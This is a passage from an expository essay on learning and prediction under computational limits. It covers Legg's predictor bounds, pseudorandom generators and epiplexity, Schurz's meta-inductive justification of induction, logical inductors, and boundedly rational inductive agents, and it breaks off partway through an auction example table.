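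Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself be about n bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequence that always defeats it would have complexity below n, because a program for that sequence needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions. The predictor would then have to learn a sequence it always gets wrong. Even so, a very short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. "Always 0", for example, learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complicated its beginning.

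A predictor of roughly this length exists. It stores the number of programs up to n bits long that produce output forever. In each round it runs all programs up to that length in parallel until that many have produced enough bits, then predicts the same next bit as one that agrees with the sequence so far. For n = 1,000, the predictor is about 1,020 bits long, plus a fixed overhead, but it has to run some 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs. Legg also proved that beyond some value of n, which he puts on the order of 1,000 for reasonable formal systems, no one can prove that any particular program learns all these sequences, even if it does.

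The difficulty remains under a time limit, because guessing the opposite of p takes only one more operation than running p. Suppose a class contains every predictor that runs within some time limit. If a learner finishes within that limit with an operation to spare, the class also contains the predictor that always guesses the opposite of the learner. A learner therefore has to be slower than the strategies in the class to compete with all of them.

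### Bits that look random to anyone in a hurry

If the sequence has to be easy to compute but the predictor doesn't, prediction is possible in principle. Legg describes a single short program that eventually predicts every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. Before guessing the next bit, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, so no physical computer could run it past a few hundred bits.

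Cryptographers rely on sequences that are easy to generate but hard to predict. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer string. No polynomial-time test can tell this string from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every constant c. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this standard exactly when no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jax, a machine learning library. Jax produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key, so anyone who has the seed can compute every bit.

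A generator with a 128-bit seed can produce about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings. A predictor that always guessed the next bit given by most of the seeds not yet ruled out would make at most 128 mistakes, but a machine checking a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to go through them once. For a good generator, no known shortcut makes the search feasible. Nobody has proved that good generators exist. Their existence depends on that of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist.

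As with remote digits of pi, a learner can safely treat such bits as coin flips if the comparison class is a short list of fast predictors fixed before the seed is drawn. If the class instead contains one predictor for each seed, every member is still fast, but one of them is never wrong, and any fast learner has a regret of about half the number of bits. A class of fast strategies can therefore be far too demanding for a fast learner.

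Finzi and colleagues use limits on computation to separate what a bounded observer can learn about data from what looks like noise to that observer. A model, in their sense, is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible string within a time limit T. For random data X, they choose the model that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the other term, for that program, is the data's *time-bounded entropy*. If a generator stretches 128 random bits into a million, the string has only 128 bits of entropy in the ordinary sense. For a fast observer, its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero, because the best model available treats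 the bits as coin flips.

Nobody can search all programs for the shortest description, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate takes the network's loss on each new batch of data, subtracts the finished network's loss, and adds up the differences over training. This sum is a regret against a comparison class that contains only the finished network. A stricter estimate is usually several times lower, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

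In one experiment, they trained networks of the kind used for language models on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which each cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Given a row of 64 cells, the networks had to predict the row 48 steps later. The estimates were for a dataset of 100 million cells.

- Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the pattern has merely moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
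- Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite value. The networks made no progress at all, so the entropy was as high as it could be and there was no epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide. The loss fell slowly throughout training, and epiplexity was high.

All three rules are equally short to write down.

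Rule 30 is easier to predict over a few steps. In another test, the networks had to predict a row of 32 cells four steps ahead, with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. For each h from 0 to 5, the network's uncertainty about the final row fell to the theoretical minimum of h bits. With five cells hidden, for example, there are 32 possible starting rows, and the minimum is five bits. The computation required grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues note that one would expect these results if the networks tried every possible combination of values for the hidden cells and discarded those that the visible results contradicted. This is the same method as eliminating seeds, and it would be just as impractical with 128 hidden cells. They infer this from the computation required and the final loss, without having identified the procedure inside the networks.

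Epiplexity does not always increase with the observer's computing budget. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others did so in 16 stages. At small budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity grew with the budget, probably because the networks were learning more about how the travelling patterns behave. Past a certain budget, the staged networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned to apply the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program but many more steps to run.

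## Which methods a finite mind should compare: Schurz's defence of induction

Putnam's argument that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that another computable predictor predicts perfectly was also an obstacle to a well-known reply to David Hume. In the eighteenth century, Hume asked what justifies induction, the practice of expecting observed patterns to continue. Logic alone does not justify it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. The past success of induction does not justify it either, because appealing to that success assumes that it will continue. The philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out that one could defend counter-induction, the rule of expecting past patterns to reverse, in the same circular way, by arguing that it has failed so far and so, by its own rule, will succeed from now on.

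In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach tried to show that induction is our best bet even if nobody can prove it reliable. His rule was to assume that the frequency observed so far will continue. If an event has a stable long-run frequency, estimates made this way will converge on it, and if it has none, Reichenbach argued, no method can succeed. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg considers this last step the argument's worst weakness. The sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on has no long-run frequency, because the share of 1s keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Yet anyone who sees the pattern can predict every bit, and a clairvoyant could do so even if there were no pattern. Reichenbach replied that an inductivist would notice the clairvoyant's good record and expect it to continue, but he never turned this into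 a proof.

Schurz (2008), in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*, defends induction using the theory behind the experts algorithm. He separates object-induction, which projects patterns in events, from meta-induction, which projects the track records of prediction methods. He proves, without assuming anything about the world, that meta-induction is approximately optimal among the methods an agent has access to. Since object-induction has the best record so far, he concludes that a meta-inductivist should keep using it.

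### The prediction game

A prediction game has an endless sequence of events e₁, e₂, e₃, …, each coded as a number between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist has a pool of m methods, which may include computer programs, human experts and self-declared clairvoyants. Before each event, every method announces a prediction between 0 and 1, and the meta-inductivist sees all of these before making its own. A loss function, such as the distance between prediction and event, gives each prediction a loss between 0 and 1. The score is 1 minus the loss, and a method's success rate is its average score so far.

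In the version that Schurz (2024) sets out in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, a method M with a total score of Sₙ(M) after n rounds has the weight

e^(η·Sₙ(M)), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)).

The meta-inductivist predicts the weighted average of the methods' predictions. Averaging removes the need for random draws if the loss function is convex, which means that an average of two predictions never loses more than the average of their two losses. For every pool and every sequence of events, the meta-inductivist's success rate after n rounds is at least

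best success rate in the pool − 1.77 · √(ln m / n).

With 100 methods and 10,000 rounds, ln m is about 4.6, and the meta-inductivist's success rate is at most 0.038 below the best method's. If the best method has a success rate of 0.80, the meta-inductivist's is at least 0.76. A method is access-optimal if it does as well in the long run as every accessible method, in every possible world.

Putnam's construction can still keep the meta-inductivist's success rate at or below one half. In that case, none of the 100 methods in the pool can have a success rate above 0.54 after 10,000 rounds, so any method that predicted this world perfectly must have been outside the pool.

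A simpler meta-inductivist would copy whichever method has the best record. Sterkenburg notes that this often works well when the leading method seldom changes, but it can fail completely against deceivers. Suppose the pool consists of four deceivers, each of which is wrong when the meta-inductivist copies it and right otherwise. The meta-inductivist copies the first and is wrong, while the other three are right. The second now has a better record than the first, so the meta-inductivist copies it and is wrong again, and the same happens with the third and the fourth. Each method has then been right in three rounds out of four, while the meta-inductivist has been wrong in all four, and the cycle restarts. Stock tips can work a little like this, when so many investors follow a tip that the price rises too far and collapses. A meta-inductivist who gave the four methods equal weight would score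 0.75 in every round in which three of them were right.

A meta-inductivist cannot predict a weighted average if only 0 and 1 are allowed, so one working alone would have to randomise. According to Sterkenburg, Schurz is reluctant to rely on this, because it works only if events do not depend on the random draws. Schurz prefers a team of meta-inductivists. If the weighted average is 0.7, seven out of ten members predict 1 and three predict 0. The guarantee then applies, up to rounding, to the team's average success. Sterkenburg finds it more natural to let one forecaster announce a probability of 0.7.

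### No free lunch

Schurz's bound holds for each sequence separately, so his guarantee for every possible world requires no assumption about which sequences are likely. The guarantee seems to conflict with the "no free lunch" theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in 1996, but that theorem concerns average success when all possible sequences count equally. Every learner then has the same average, which is one half for bits. Counting all sequences equally amounts to assuming that each bit is a fair coin flip, and Schurz points out that this assumption makes learning from experience impossible.

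The two results are compatible. The best predictor has a regret of 1.23 against the two constant guesses on every sequence of ten bits. Compared with "always 0", it makes 1.23 more mistakes on each of the 638 sequences with at most five 1s. It makes fewer mistakes on the other 386, including 8.77 fewer on the sequence of ten 1s. The differences cancel out over all 1,024 sequences, as Wolpert's theorem requires, but the predictor's losses are always small while some of its gains are large.

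### From track records to induction

In a world where clairvoyants had the best record, meta-induction would recommend clairvoyance. The case for object-induction therefore depends on its actual record, which is hard to establish. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, asks which methods count as object-induction, since projecting past patterns works well for sunrises and badly for stock prices. Sterkenburg avoids the question by treating the scientific method as one strategy, with horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues among its rivals.

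Even then, many weak rivals can together outweigh the method with the best record. With 100 methods after 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.19. If science leads each of its 99 rivals by ten correct predictions, it has less than 7% of the total weight. If it leads by fifty, it has over 99%, and the meta-inductivist's next prediction is almost the same as science's.

Sterkenburg concludes that Schurz's argument can at best justify following science for now, since a rival may overtake it later. Schurz accepts that the justification depends on present evidence, and compares it to the support for a scientific theory, which new evidence can also overturn. He gives more weight to the objection that the standard game covers only the next event, and he extends it to predictions about the distant future. He concedes that laws supposed to hold forever need principles beyond predictive success.

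### An infinite pool and a growing one

Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?*, proved that meta-induction can fail if the pool of methods is infinite. His methods form an endlessly branching tree. In the first round, half predict 0 and half predict 1. Each half splits the same way in the second round, and so on. Whatever the outcomes, some method has been right in every round. The methods' past records give no reason to favour either branch, so the meta-inductivist predicts the weighted average, ½, and scores ½ in every round.

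This is the class of all weather schedules from the ten-day example, extended to infinitely many days. After n rounds the tree contains 2ⁿ different series of predictions. With m = 2ⁿ, the bound allows a shortfall of 1.47, which guarantees nothing because no success rate can exceed 1.

Schurz's defence is that real minds are finite and can consider only finitely many methods. Sterkenburg agrees that science and its proposed rivals make up a finite pool, but a guarantee is only as good as the case that the pool represents everything we could do. In a follow-up, *The Metainductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies* (2019), he argues that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle an expanding pool, because people keep inventing methods and a theorem about the current list doesn't cover later additions. Restarting the game whenever a method is added would not help much.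 With 100 methods and a restart every 100 rounds, the possible shortfall never falls below 0.38.

Schurz's *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2021) answered both critics by extending the theorem to pools that grow without limit, as long as the number of methods m(n) grows less than exponentially. More exactly, ln m(n) must grow more slowly than n for the bound to go to zero. Another published condition, that m(n)/eⁿ goes to zero, is too weak because it allows a pool of 2ⁿ methods, which is enough to build Arnold's tree.

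| Methods after n rounds | Possible shortfall, n = 10,000 | Possible shortfall, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 100 + n | 0.054 | 0.007 |
| e^√n | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 2ⁿ | 1.47 | 1.47 |

Any mind that can take up only a limited number of new methods per round meets the condition easily. This is a good reply to Sterkenburg, but the guarantee is weak for methods that join late. A new method has no scores for the rounds before it joined, and a common remedy is to give it the learner's own scores for those rounds. The bound in the second row allows an average shortfall of 0.054 per round, or about 540 points over 10,000 rounds. A method that joined 500 rounds ago could therefore have been right in every round since, and the meta-inductivist wrong in every one, without violating the bound.

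Schurz also allows some infinite pools. He groups together methods that have made the same predictions so far, and requires the number of groups to grow less than linearly. This is much stricter than the condition for growing pools. Methods that have always agreed have identical records, so the meta-inductivist cannot use those records to choose between them when they first disagree, and may lose a round each time a group splits. Splits therefore have to become rare, whereas in Arnold's tree every group splits in every round.

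### Who belongs in the pool?

Schurz calls a method externally accessible if the agent can see its predictions, even without understanding the method, and internally accessible if the agent can also carry it out. Leaving inaccessible methods out of the comparison is reasonable because an agent can't follow predictions it never sees, and because doing so doesn't assume anything about which methods work.

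But access depends partly on the agent's own choices. Someone who never looks at the weather forecast faces a lower standard than someone who does. Time and effort matter too. An agent that can carry out any 100-bit program has internal access to each of about 10³⁰ methods, but has no time to run them all. Access alone does not determine which of them belong in the pool, so a limited agent's pool must also be restricted by time or effort.

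Simplicity also matters, because the easily accessible methods include some odd ones that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous. One predicts that emeralds will be green until tonight and blue from tomorrow, another that they will turn blue the day after, and so on. All have the same record to date as the method that always predicts green, so Bakshi argues that track records can't single out object-induction even for now. Schurz would exclude Goodman's methods because they are algorithmically more complex. Bakshi objects that excluding them assumes in advance that none of them is right, which is itself an inductive assumption.

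If the pool contains the ordinary method and 99 Goodman methods that switch on different days, only one method predicts blue tomorrow, and 99% of the weight is on green. But someone could add a thousand methods that all switch tomorrow and differ only later, and then most of the weight would be on blue. So Bakshi's objection holds, but its effect on the next prediction depends on which methods are in the pool.

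Giving complicated methods smaller starting weights is a milder remedy than excluding them. Sterkenburg explains that the bound for a method with starting weight w then contains ln(1/w) instead of ln m. For a method that starts with a millionth of the total weight, the possible shortfall after 10,000 rounds rises from about 0.04 to about 0.07. Sterkenburg prefers equal weights because they give the strongest guarantee that covers all methods alike. Unequal weights still favour simplicity, but a complicated method that kept being right would eventually prevail, which it could not do if it were excluded.

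The guarantee is worth little when the pool contains only poor methods. Suppose the 100 methods are astrologers who do no better than chance on yes-or-no events. After 10,000 rounds, the meta-inductivist is guaranteed a success rate of only 0.46, while anyone who always predicts ½ scores exactly 0.50. The theorem guarantees more than 0.50 only if some method in the pool has a success rate above 0.54. Schurz accepts that an optimal method may be only the best of several bad ones. An agent who knows only astrologers and one who also reads the weather bureau's forecasts can both be access-optimal, although the second predicts far better. The difference comes from how they found their methods, which the theorem does not cover.

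## Beliefs about mathematics that no fast trader can exploit

The methods in Schurz's pool predict events, and we soon see whether they were right. Mathematical claims are already true or false, but finding a proof may take too long. For example, someone who knows exactly which program a computer is running can still be unsure what it will print. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues asked in *Logical Induction* (2016) how a reasoner should assign probabilities to such claims before it has had time to settle them.

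The laws of probability are too strict for a reasoner with limited computation to follow when judging mathematical claims. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, because a true mathematical statement follows from any statement. A perfectly consistent reasoner therefore has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. The usual argument for obeying these laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together lose money whatever happens. With mathematical claims, a bookmaker can arrange one by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner has not yet worked out.

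Garrabrant and colleagues therefore rule out only unlimited losses to a fast bookmaker. The comparison class now consists of strategies for betting against the learner, which need not be able to perform the learner's task.

### Prices, proofs and traders

Every day the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each statement in some formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.30 means a probability of 30%. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at these prices. A theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements over time. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

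A trader is a program that writes an order for each day n in time polynomial in n, so it can spend longer on later orders. Each order is a formula that converts prices up to and including that day's into quantities to buy or sell. One simple trader buys whichever is cheaper, a claim or its double negation, and sells the other, in amounts proportional to the price difference. It can profit without determining whether the claim is true.

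A truth assignment marks each statement true or false. The assignments allowed on a given day are those that follow the basic rules of logic, such as giving a statement and its negation opposite marks, and agree with the theorems proved by then. Each allowed assignment gives a value to the trader's cash and shares. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all assignments allowed on each day, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

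A market that paid out only when a proof arrived would miss some of a trader's gains. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, and the prover then establishes "A or B" without ever proving either one. Under every remaining truth assignment, the shares cost $5 and are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that paying only on proof prices provability, whereas using truth assignments makes the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one even if neither has a proof.

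### A family of statements at 30 cents

Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Let the nth statement be that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Running the program on input n proves the nth statement. Suppose the nth statement goes on sale at 0.30 on day n and the prover settles it before the next day.

A trader that buys one share of each statement pays 30 cents per share, and each share is soon worth a dollar. After 100 statements the trader is $70 ahead, and its net worth has never fallen below minus 30 cents. A market that kept pricing these statements at 30 cents forever would therefore be exploitable. If the proofs took longer, the trader could wait for each one before buying again, and its profit would still grow without limit, but more slowly.

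In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built, the traders' orders determine the prices. Suppose, for example, that there are only two traders. The buyer orders one share at any price up to 0.80, and its order shrinks gradually to zero as the price rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The seller estimates that only a fifth of the statements are true and sells ten shares for every dollar by which the price exceeds 0.20.

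| Price | Buyer's order | Seller's order | Combined order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.30 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| 0.85 | +0.5 | −6.5 | −6 |
| 0.90 | 0 | −7 | −7 |

The orders cancel at a price of 0.30, so each statement that proves true costs the seller 70 cents. If the seller started with $7, it has nothing left after ten such statements and has to stop trading. Only the buyer's order then remains, and the combined order is zero only if the price rises to 0.90 or more. Another trader who would buy at any price below 0.99 would push the price higher. The buyer has made $7, all from the seller, and the reasoner that sets the prices has lost nothing.

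### Why orders must change smoothly

Today's prices and today's orders depend on each other, so a suitable price may not exist. For example, if a trader could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.50" at every price below 0.50 and sell it at every price from 0.50 up, no price would bring the order to zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues require each order to be a continuous function of the prices. A trader may switch from buying a full share at 0.499 to selling one at 0.501, but its order must pass through zero somewhere in between. To find prices for many statements at once, they use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point fixed. Their map raises the price of whatever the traders would buy and lowers the price of whatever they would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, traders buy only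 at $1 and sell only at $0, so they can't gain under any truth assignment.

### Budgets, a trading firm and a search for prices

The whole algorithm then runs as follows.

1. List all traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that has produced no valid order when its time is up makes no trade that day.
2. On day n, run the first n traders on the list.
3. Give each trader separate accounts with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down an account's orders whenever some open truth assignment would otherwise take its losses beyond its budget.
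4. Multiply the orders of the kth trader's b-dollar account by 2^(−k−b), and add them all up into the order of a single trading firm.
5. Search through fractions for prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars under any truth assignment, and publish them.

Because of the time limits in step 1, nobody has to know which programs would eventually finish. That requirement stopped a learner from competing with all computable predictors. The third trader's $2 account has a weight of 1/32, and the weights shrink fast enough that all the accounts together can lose at most $2.

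Step 5 keeps the firm's total gains below $1 forever. If some trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk, one of its accounts would be large enough to cover that risk, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of the profits. The firm's gains would then be unlimited too, which step 5 rules out. By the same calculation, if the kth trader never risks as much as b dollars, its profit from day k onwards stays below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader and a budget of $1, that limit is $6,144.

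### What the traders force the prices to learn

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) briefly gives the general argument that if prices failed to reflect a pattern that some polynomial-time method could detect, a trader using that method would exploit them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the main theorems by constructing such traders.

The price of every statement converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever while holding at most one share. In the limit, provable statements have a price of 1, refutable statements have a price of 0, and the prices obey the laws of probability. But a reasoner could get the limiting prices of provable and refutable statements right by pricing everything at 0 and correcting each price when a proof arrived. The more interesting results concern the prices before a proof arrives.

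If a polynomial-time program can write out a family of theorems one by one, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, the price of "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" approaches 1 even if checking the nth case takes 10ⁿ days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking results that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proofs. After enough of the results have held up, Hardy can reasonably trust the next one before he has a proof. The prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" also eventually add up to about 1 for each new input, even while nothing indicates which is right.

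A logical inductor becomes nearly certain of each case, but not of the general statement "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input". If that statement's price approached 1, the price of its negation would approach 0. A trader could then buy one share of the negation for 50 cents, the next for 25 cents, and so on, getting unlimited shares for a dollar in total. No proof ever excludes the negation, so some truth assignment that hasn't been ruled out always values each of those shares at a dollar. A logical inductor therefore never becomes certain of a generalisation that has no proof, even a true one. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can, in the limit, be both logically consistent and certain of every true generalisation.

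A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements it prices near 0.80 are true, and likewise for other prices. The theorem guarantees this match between price and frequency only if the frequency settles down. If the frequency keeps swinging, the theorem guarantees only that it returns close to the price infinitely often. For example, suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is entirely true or entirely false depending on whether some very remote digit of pi is even. If the digit is unpredictable, 0.50 is the right price for every statement. Yet after a block of a billion true statements, nearly all the statements priced at 0.50 so far have been true.

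An agent can also fake calibration by pricing a few certain truths at 0.80 to make up for other errors. A stronger theorem rules this out. If a trader can pick out a group of statements, perhaps by their prices, and the frequency of truth in the group settles, then the average price in the group must match that frequency. The average error goes to zero even if the frequency never settles, provided a fast program can find out how the earlier statements in the group turned out before the next one needs a price.

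When a sequence of claims looks random to every trader, the price approaches the fraction of the claims that are true. Claims that some remote digit of pi is a 7 end up priced at about 0.10, provided no trader can single out a subset of them that is true more or less often than that. If the price stayed at 0.07, a trader could buy one share at a time, wait for the answer, and make an average of three cents per share.

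### Smaller and larger classes of traders

These theorems rely on traders that need different amounts of computation. The traders that enforce consistency in the limit can write the order for day n in about log n steps, so a much smaller class of traders would be enough for that result. The trader that prevents unjustified certainty, as Garrabrant and colleagues define it, takes roughly n³ log n steps. A class limited to n² steps would exclude it, though a faster program might serve the same purpose.

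Learning before the proofs arrive depends much more directly on the class of traders, because a trader has to write out the nth statement by day n. With linear-time traders, the theorem would cover only families of statements that a linear-time program can write out. A larger class could force some prices toward 0 or 1 sooner. Suppose the nth statement is that the 2ⁿth digit of pi is a 7. No known method finds that digit in polynomial time, so as far as anyone knows the price should stay near 0.10 on day n. Traders with 10ⁿ steps could compute the digit, so the price would have to be close to 0 or 1 on the same day.

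If traders have no time limit, no computable market can meet the standard, by a version of Putnam's argument. Each day, a trader can bet on the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.50". It first runs the market's program to find the price. If the price is below 0.50, the sentence is true and the trader buys a share. Otherwise the sentence is false and the trader sells one. Either way it gains at least 50 cents, and it can wait for each sentence to be settled before trading again. Requiring orders to vary continuously with price does not prevent this, because the order is already a fixed number when the market opens.

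The argument also shows that no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time trader could then do the same thing. As with predicting bits, the learner has to be slower than its comparison class.

Polynomial time is thus partly a convention. Garrabrant and colleagues chose it because combining polynomial-time programs yields another polynomial-time program, which simplifies the proofs, and they say the construction would work with other classes. Using the price of the nth statement on day n is also a convention. A polynomial-time program can list a family two statements at a time, or n² at a time, so the prices eventually keep up with those faster schedules as well.

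### How long is "eventually"?

The most serious criticism is that the guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are replaced on any finite number of days. One could therefore set every price to zero for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days without violating the criterion. There is also no general way to compute how long convergence will take. If a program could calculate, for every theorem and every level below 1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level, one could use the prices to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which no program can do for a theory as rich as arithmetic.

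Commenters on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, debated this under a post titled *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*. One argued that half of theoretical computer science consists of results about behaviour in the limit, and that the paper's achievement was to prove that a method with these properties exists at all. Another replied that such results are encouraging when good finite behaviour usually accompanies them, but that there is little reason to expect it when even the waiting time is uncomputable. The same objection applies to the theorems about learning early, which also begin to hold only "eventually".

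A third reply was that critics were asking for the wrong kind of bound. A market can limit how much each trader wins in total, but it cannot rule out that some trader will multiply its money tenfold after a given date, because a trader may have a hard fact built into its program. Similarly, online learning theory bounds the number of mistakes but not when they will happen.

This is a good defense of the algorithm, whose ceiling is 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, but the criterion alone doesn't imply any such figure. The ceiling is also enormous. A program only 20 bits long could easily be the millionth on the list, and its ceiling on a $1 budget would then have about 300,000 digits. One commenter suggested weighting traders by the length of their programs instead. With a weight of 2^(−20), the ceiling would fall to about $6.3 million, which would still let the algorithm wrongly price about nine million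 statements in one simple pattern at 0.30.

In any case, the algorithm would take too long to run. If the firm's order mentions 100 statements, step 5 may have to check 2¹⁰⁰ truth assignments, about 10³⁰, for each set of prices it tries. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor, which influenced practical methods of combining forecasts. They suggest trying a small set of very fast traders in a limited domain, with approximate prices. One of the forum's commenters, who uses logical induction in research, doubted that a practical algorithm would look much like this one, because finding prices that balance continuous orders is so hard.

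The theorems about logical inductors describe behaviour in the limit, but some later work uses bets to check a particular set of answers at a particular time. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes resistance to bounded Dutch books as both a definition of understanding in language models and a training target. It draws on the older idea that a reasoner may quote a range of prices instead of a single one. If a model gives 90% to A and 90% to "if A then B", its probability for B has to lie between 80% and 90%. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can calculate such bounds exactly. A trained model would approximate them quickly, and the exact calculation would serve as an audit. The same reasoning shows how doubt builds up over a long argument, since a conclusion that needs ten premises, each 99% certain, may be only 90% certain. But when a language model writes out its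 reasoning, nothing in the text marks an early error, and the model's final confidence may not reflect it.

Logical inductors might also be useful in programs that read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses agents that cooperate only if they can prove a required statement within a fixed budget. Such an agent treats a statement it has nearly proved the same as one it knows nothing about. A logical inductor would let it assign degrees of belief to unproved statements. But a logical inductor can't direct its effort towards the question that matters most at the moment, and it assigns probabilities without choosing actions. Oesterheld and colleagues took up the problem of choosing actions.

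## Choosing without computing the answer: digits of pi and offers that predict the chooser

An agent could try to act on a logical inductor's probabilities, but it sees only the rewards of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes that an action is bad, it may never take that action and so never correct the belief. Oesterheld and colleagues instead built a theory of choice directly, starting from two decision problems that the standard theory of rationality can't handle.

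In the first example, the agent can take a sure 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing if it is 0. As with Savage's bet on pi, the standard theory prescribes only computing the digit. Yet an agent that can't predict the digit better than a coin flip should surely take the 0.6.

The second example is the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A safe option pays 1/2. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic and knows everything that follows from its situation, including its own choice. If it will choose the safe option, the risky option is worth 1 and is the better choice. If it will choose the risky option, that option is worth 0 and the safe one is better. So no such agent can both know what the options are worth and choose the better one.

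The offer simplifies a scenario from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), in which a seller profits on average by predicting which of two boxes a buyer will choose. Players who try to predict each other in a game face a milder form of the same difficulty.

### Promises and tests

In each round, the agent picks one option from a finite set, announces an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. It compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round.

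The agent must meet two conditions. The first is that it does not overestimate on average in the long run. For every ε > 0, from some round T onwards,

(1/T) · Σ (estimate − reward) ≤ ε, summed over the first T rounds.

The second condition is that the agent *covers* every hypothesis in the class. The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate, and tests a hypothesis by choosing the option it recommends. A hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests so far, of the reward minus the promise. Covering a hypothesis means that if the agent rejects it infinitely often, its record goes to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

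Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both conditions a boundedly rational inductive agent. Such an agent could avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1, but then it would have to earn 1 on average. If it always estimated 0, it could not overestimate, but it would have to show that every hypothesis promising more had failed.

Without promises, an agent could follow whichever hypothesis had earned the most per test, but this can favor a worse hypothesis that was tested on better options. Suppose that each option is a number and pays that number. One hypothesis recommends the largest number, and another recommends the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest if none is above 1/2. If the agent tests the first when the options are 0.1 and 0.4, and the second when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6. The second looks better, although the first would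 have earned 0.9 on the same test. Promises remove this bias. The first hypothesis can promise 0.4 in one round and 0.9 in another and keep both promises, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it.

### An auction on the adversarial offer

The agent can meet both conditions by running an auction in each round. Each hypothesis has some virtual currency and bids the reward it promises, or everything it has if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time.

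Suppose the agent has two hypotheses and faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer repeatedly. The bold hypothesis recommends the risky option and promises 0.9, and the cautious one recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. Each starts with a wealth of 1 and receives an allowance of 0.2/n after round n.

| Round | Bold hypothesis's wealth | Its bid | Cautious hypothesis's bid | Agent's choice | Reward |
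|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | risky | 0 |
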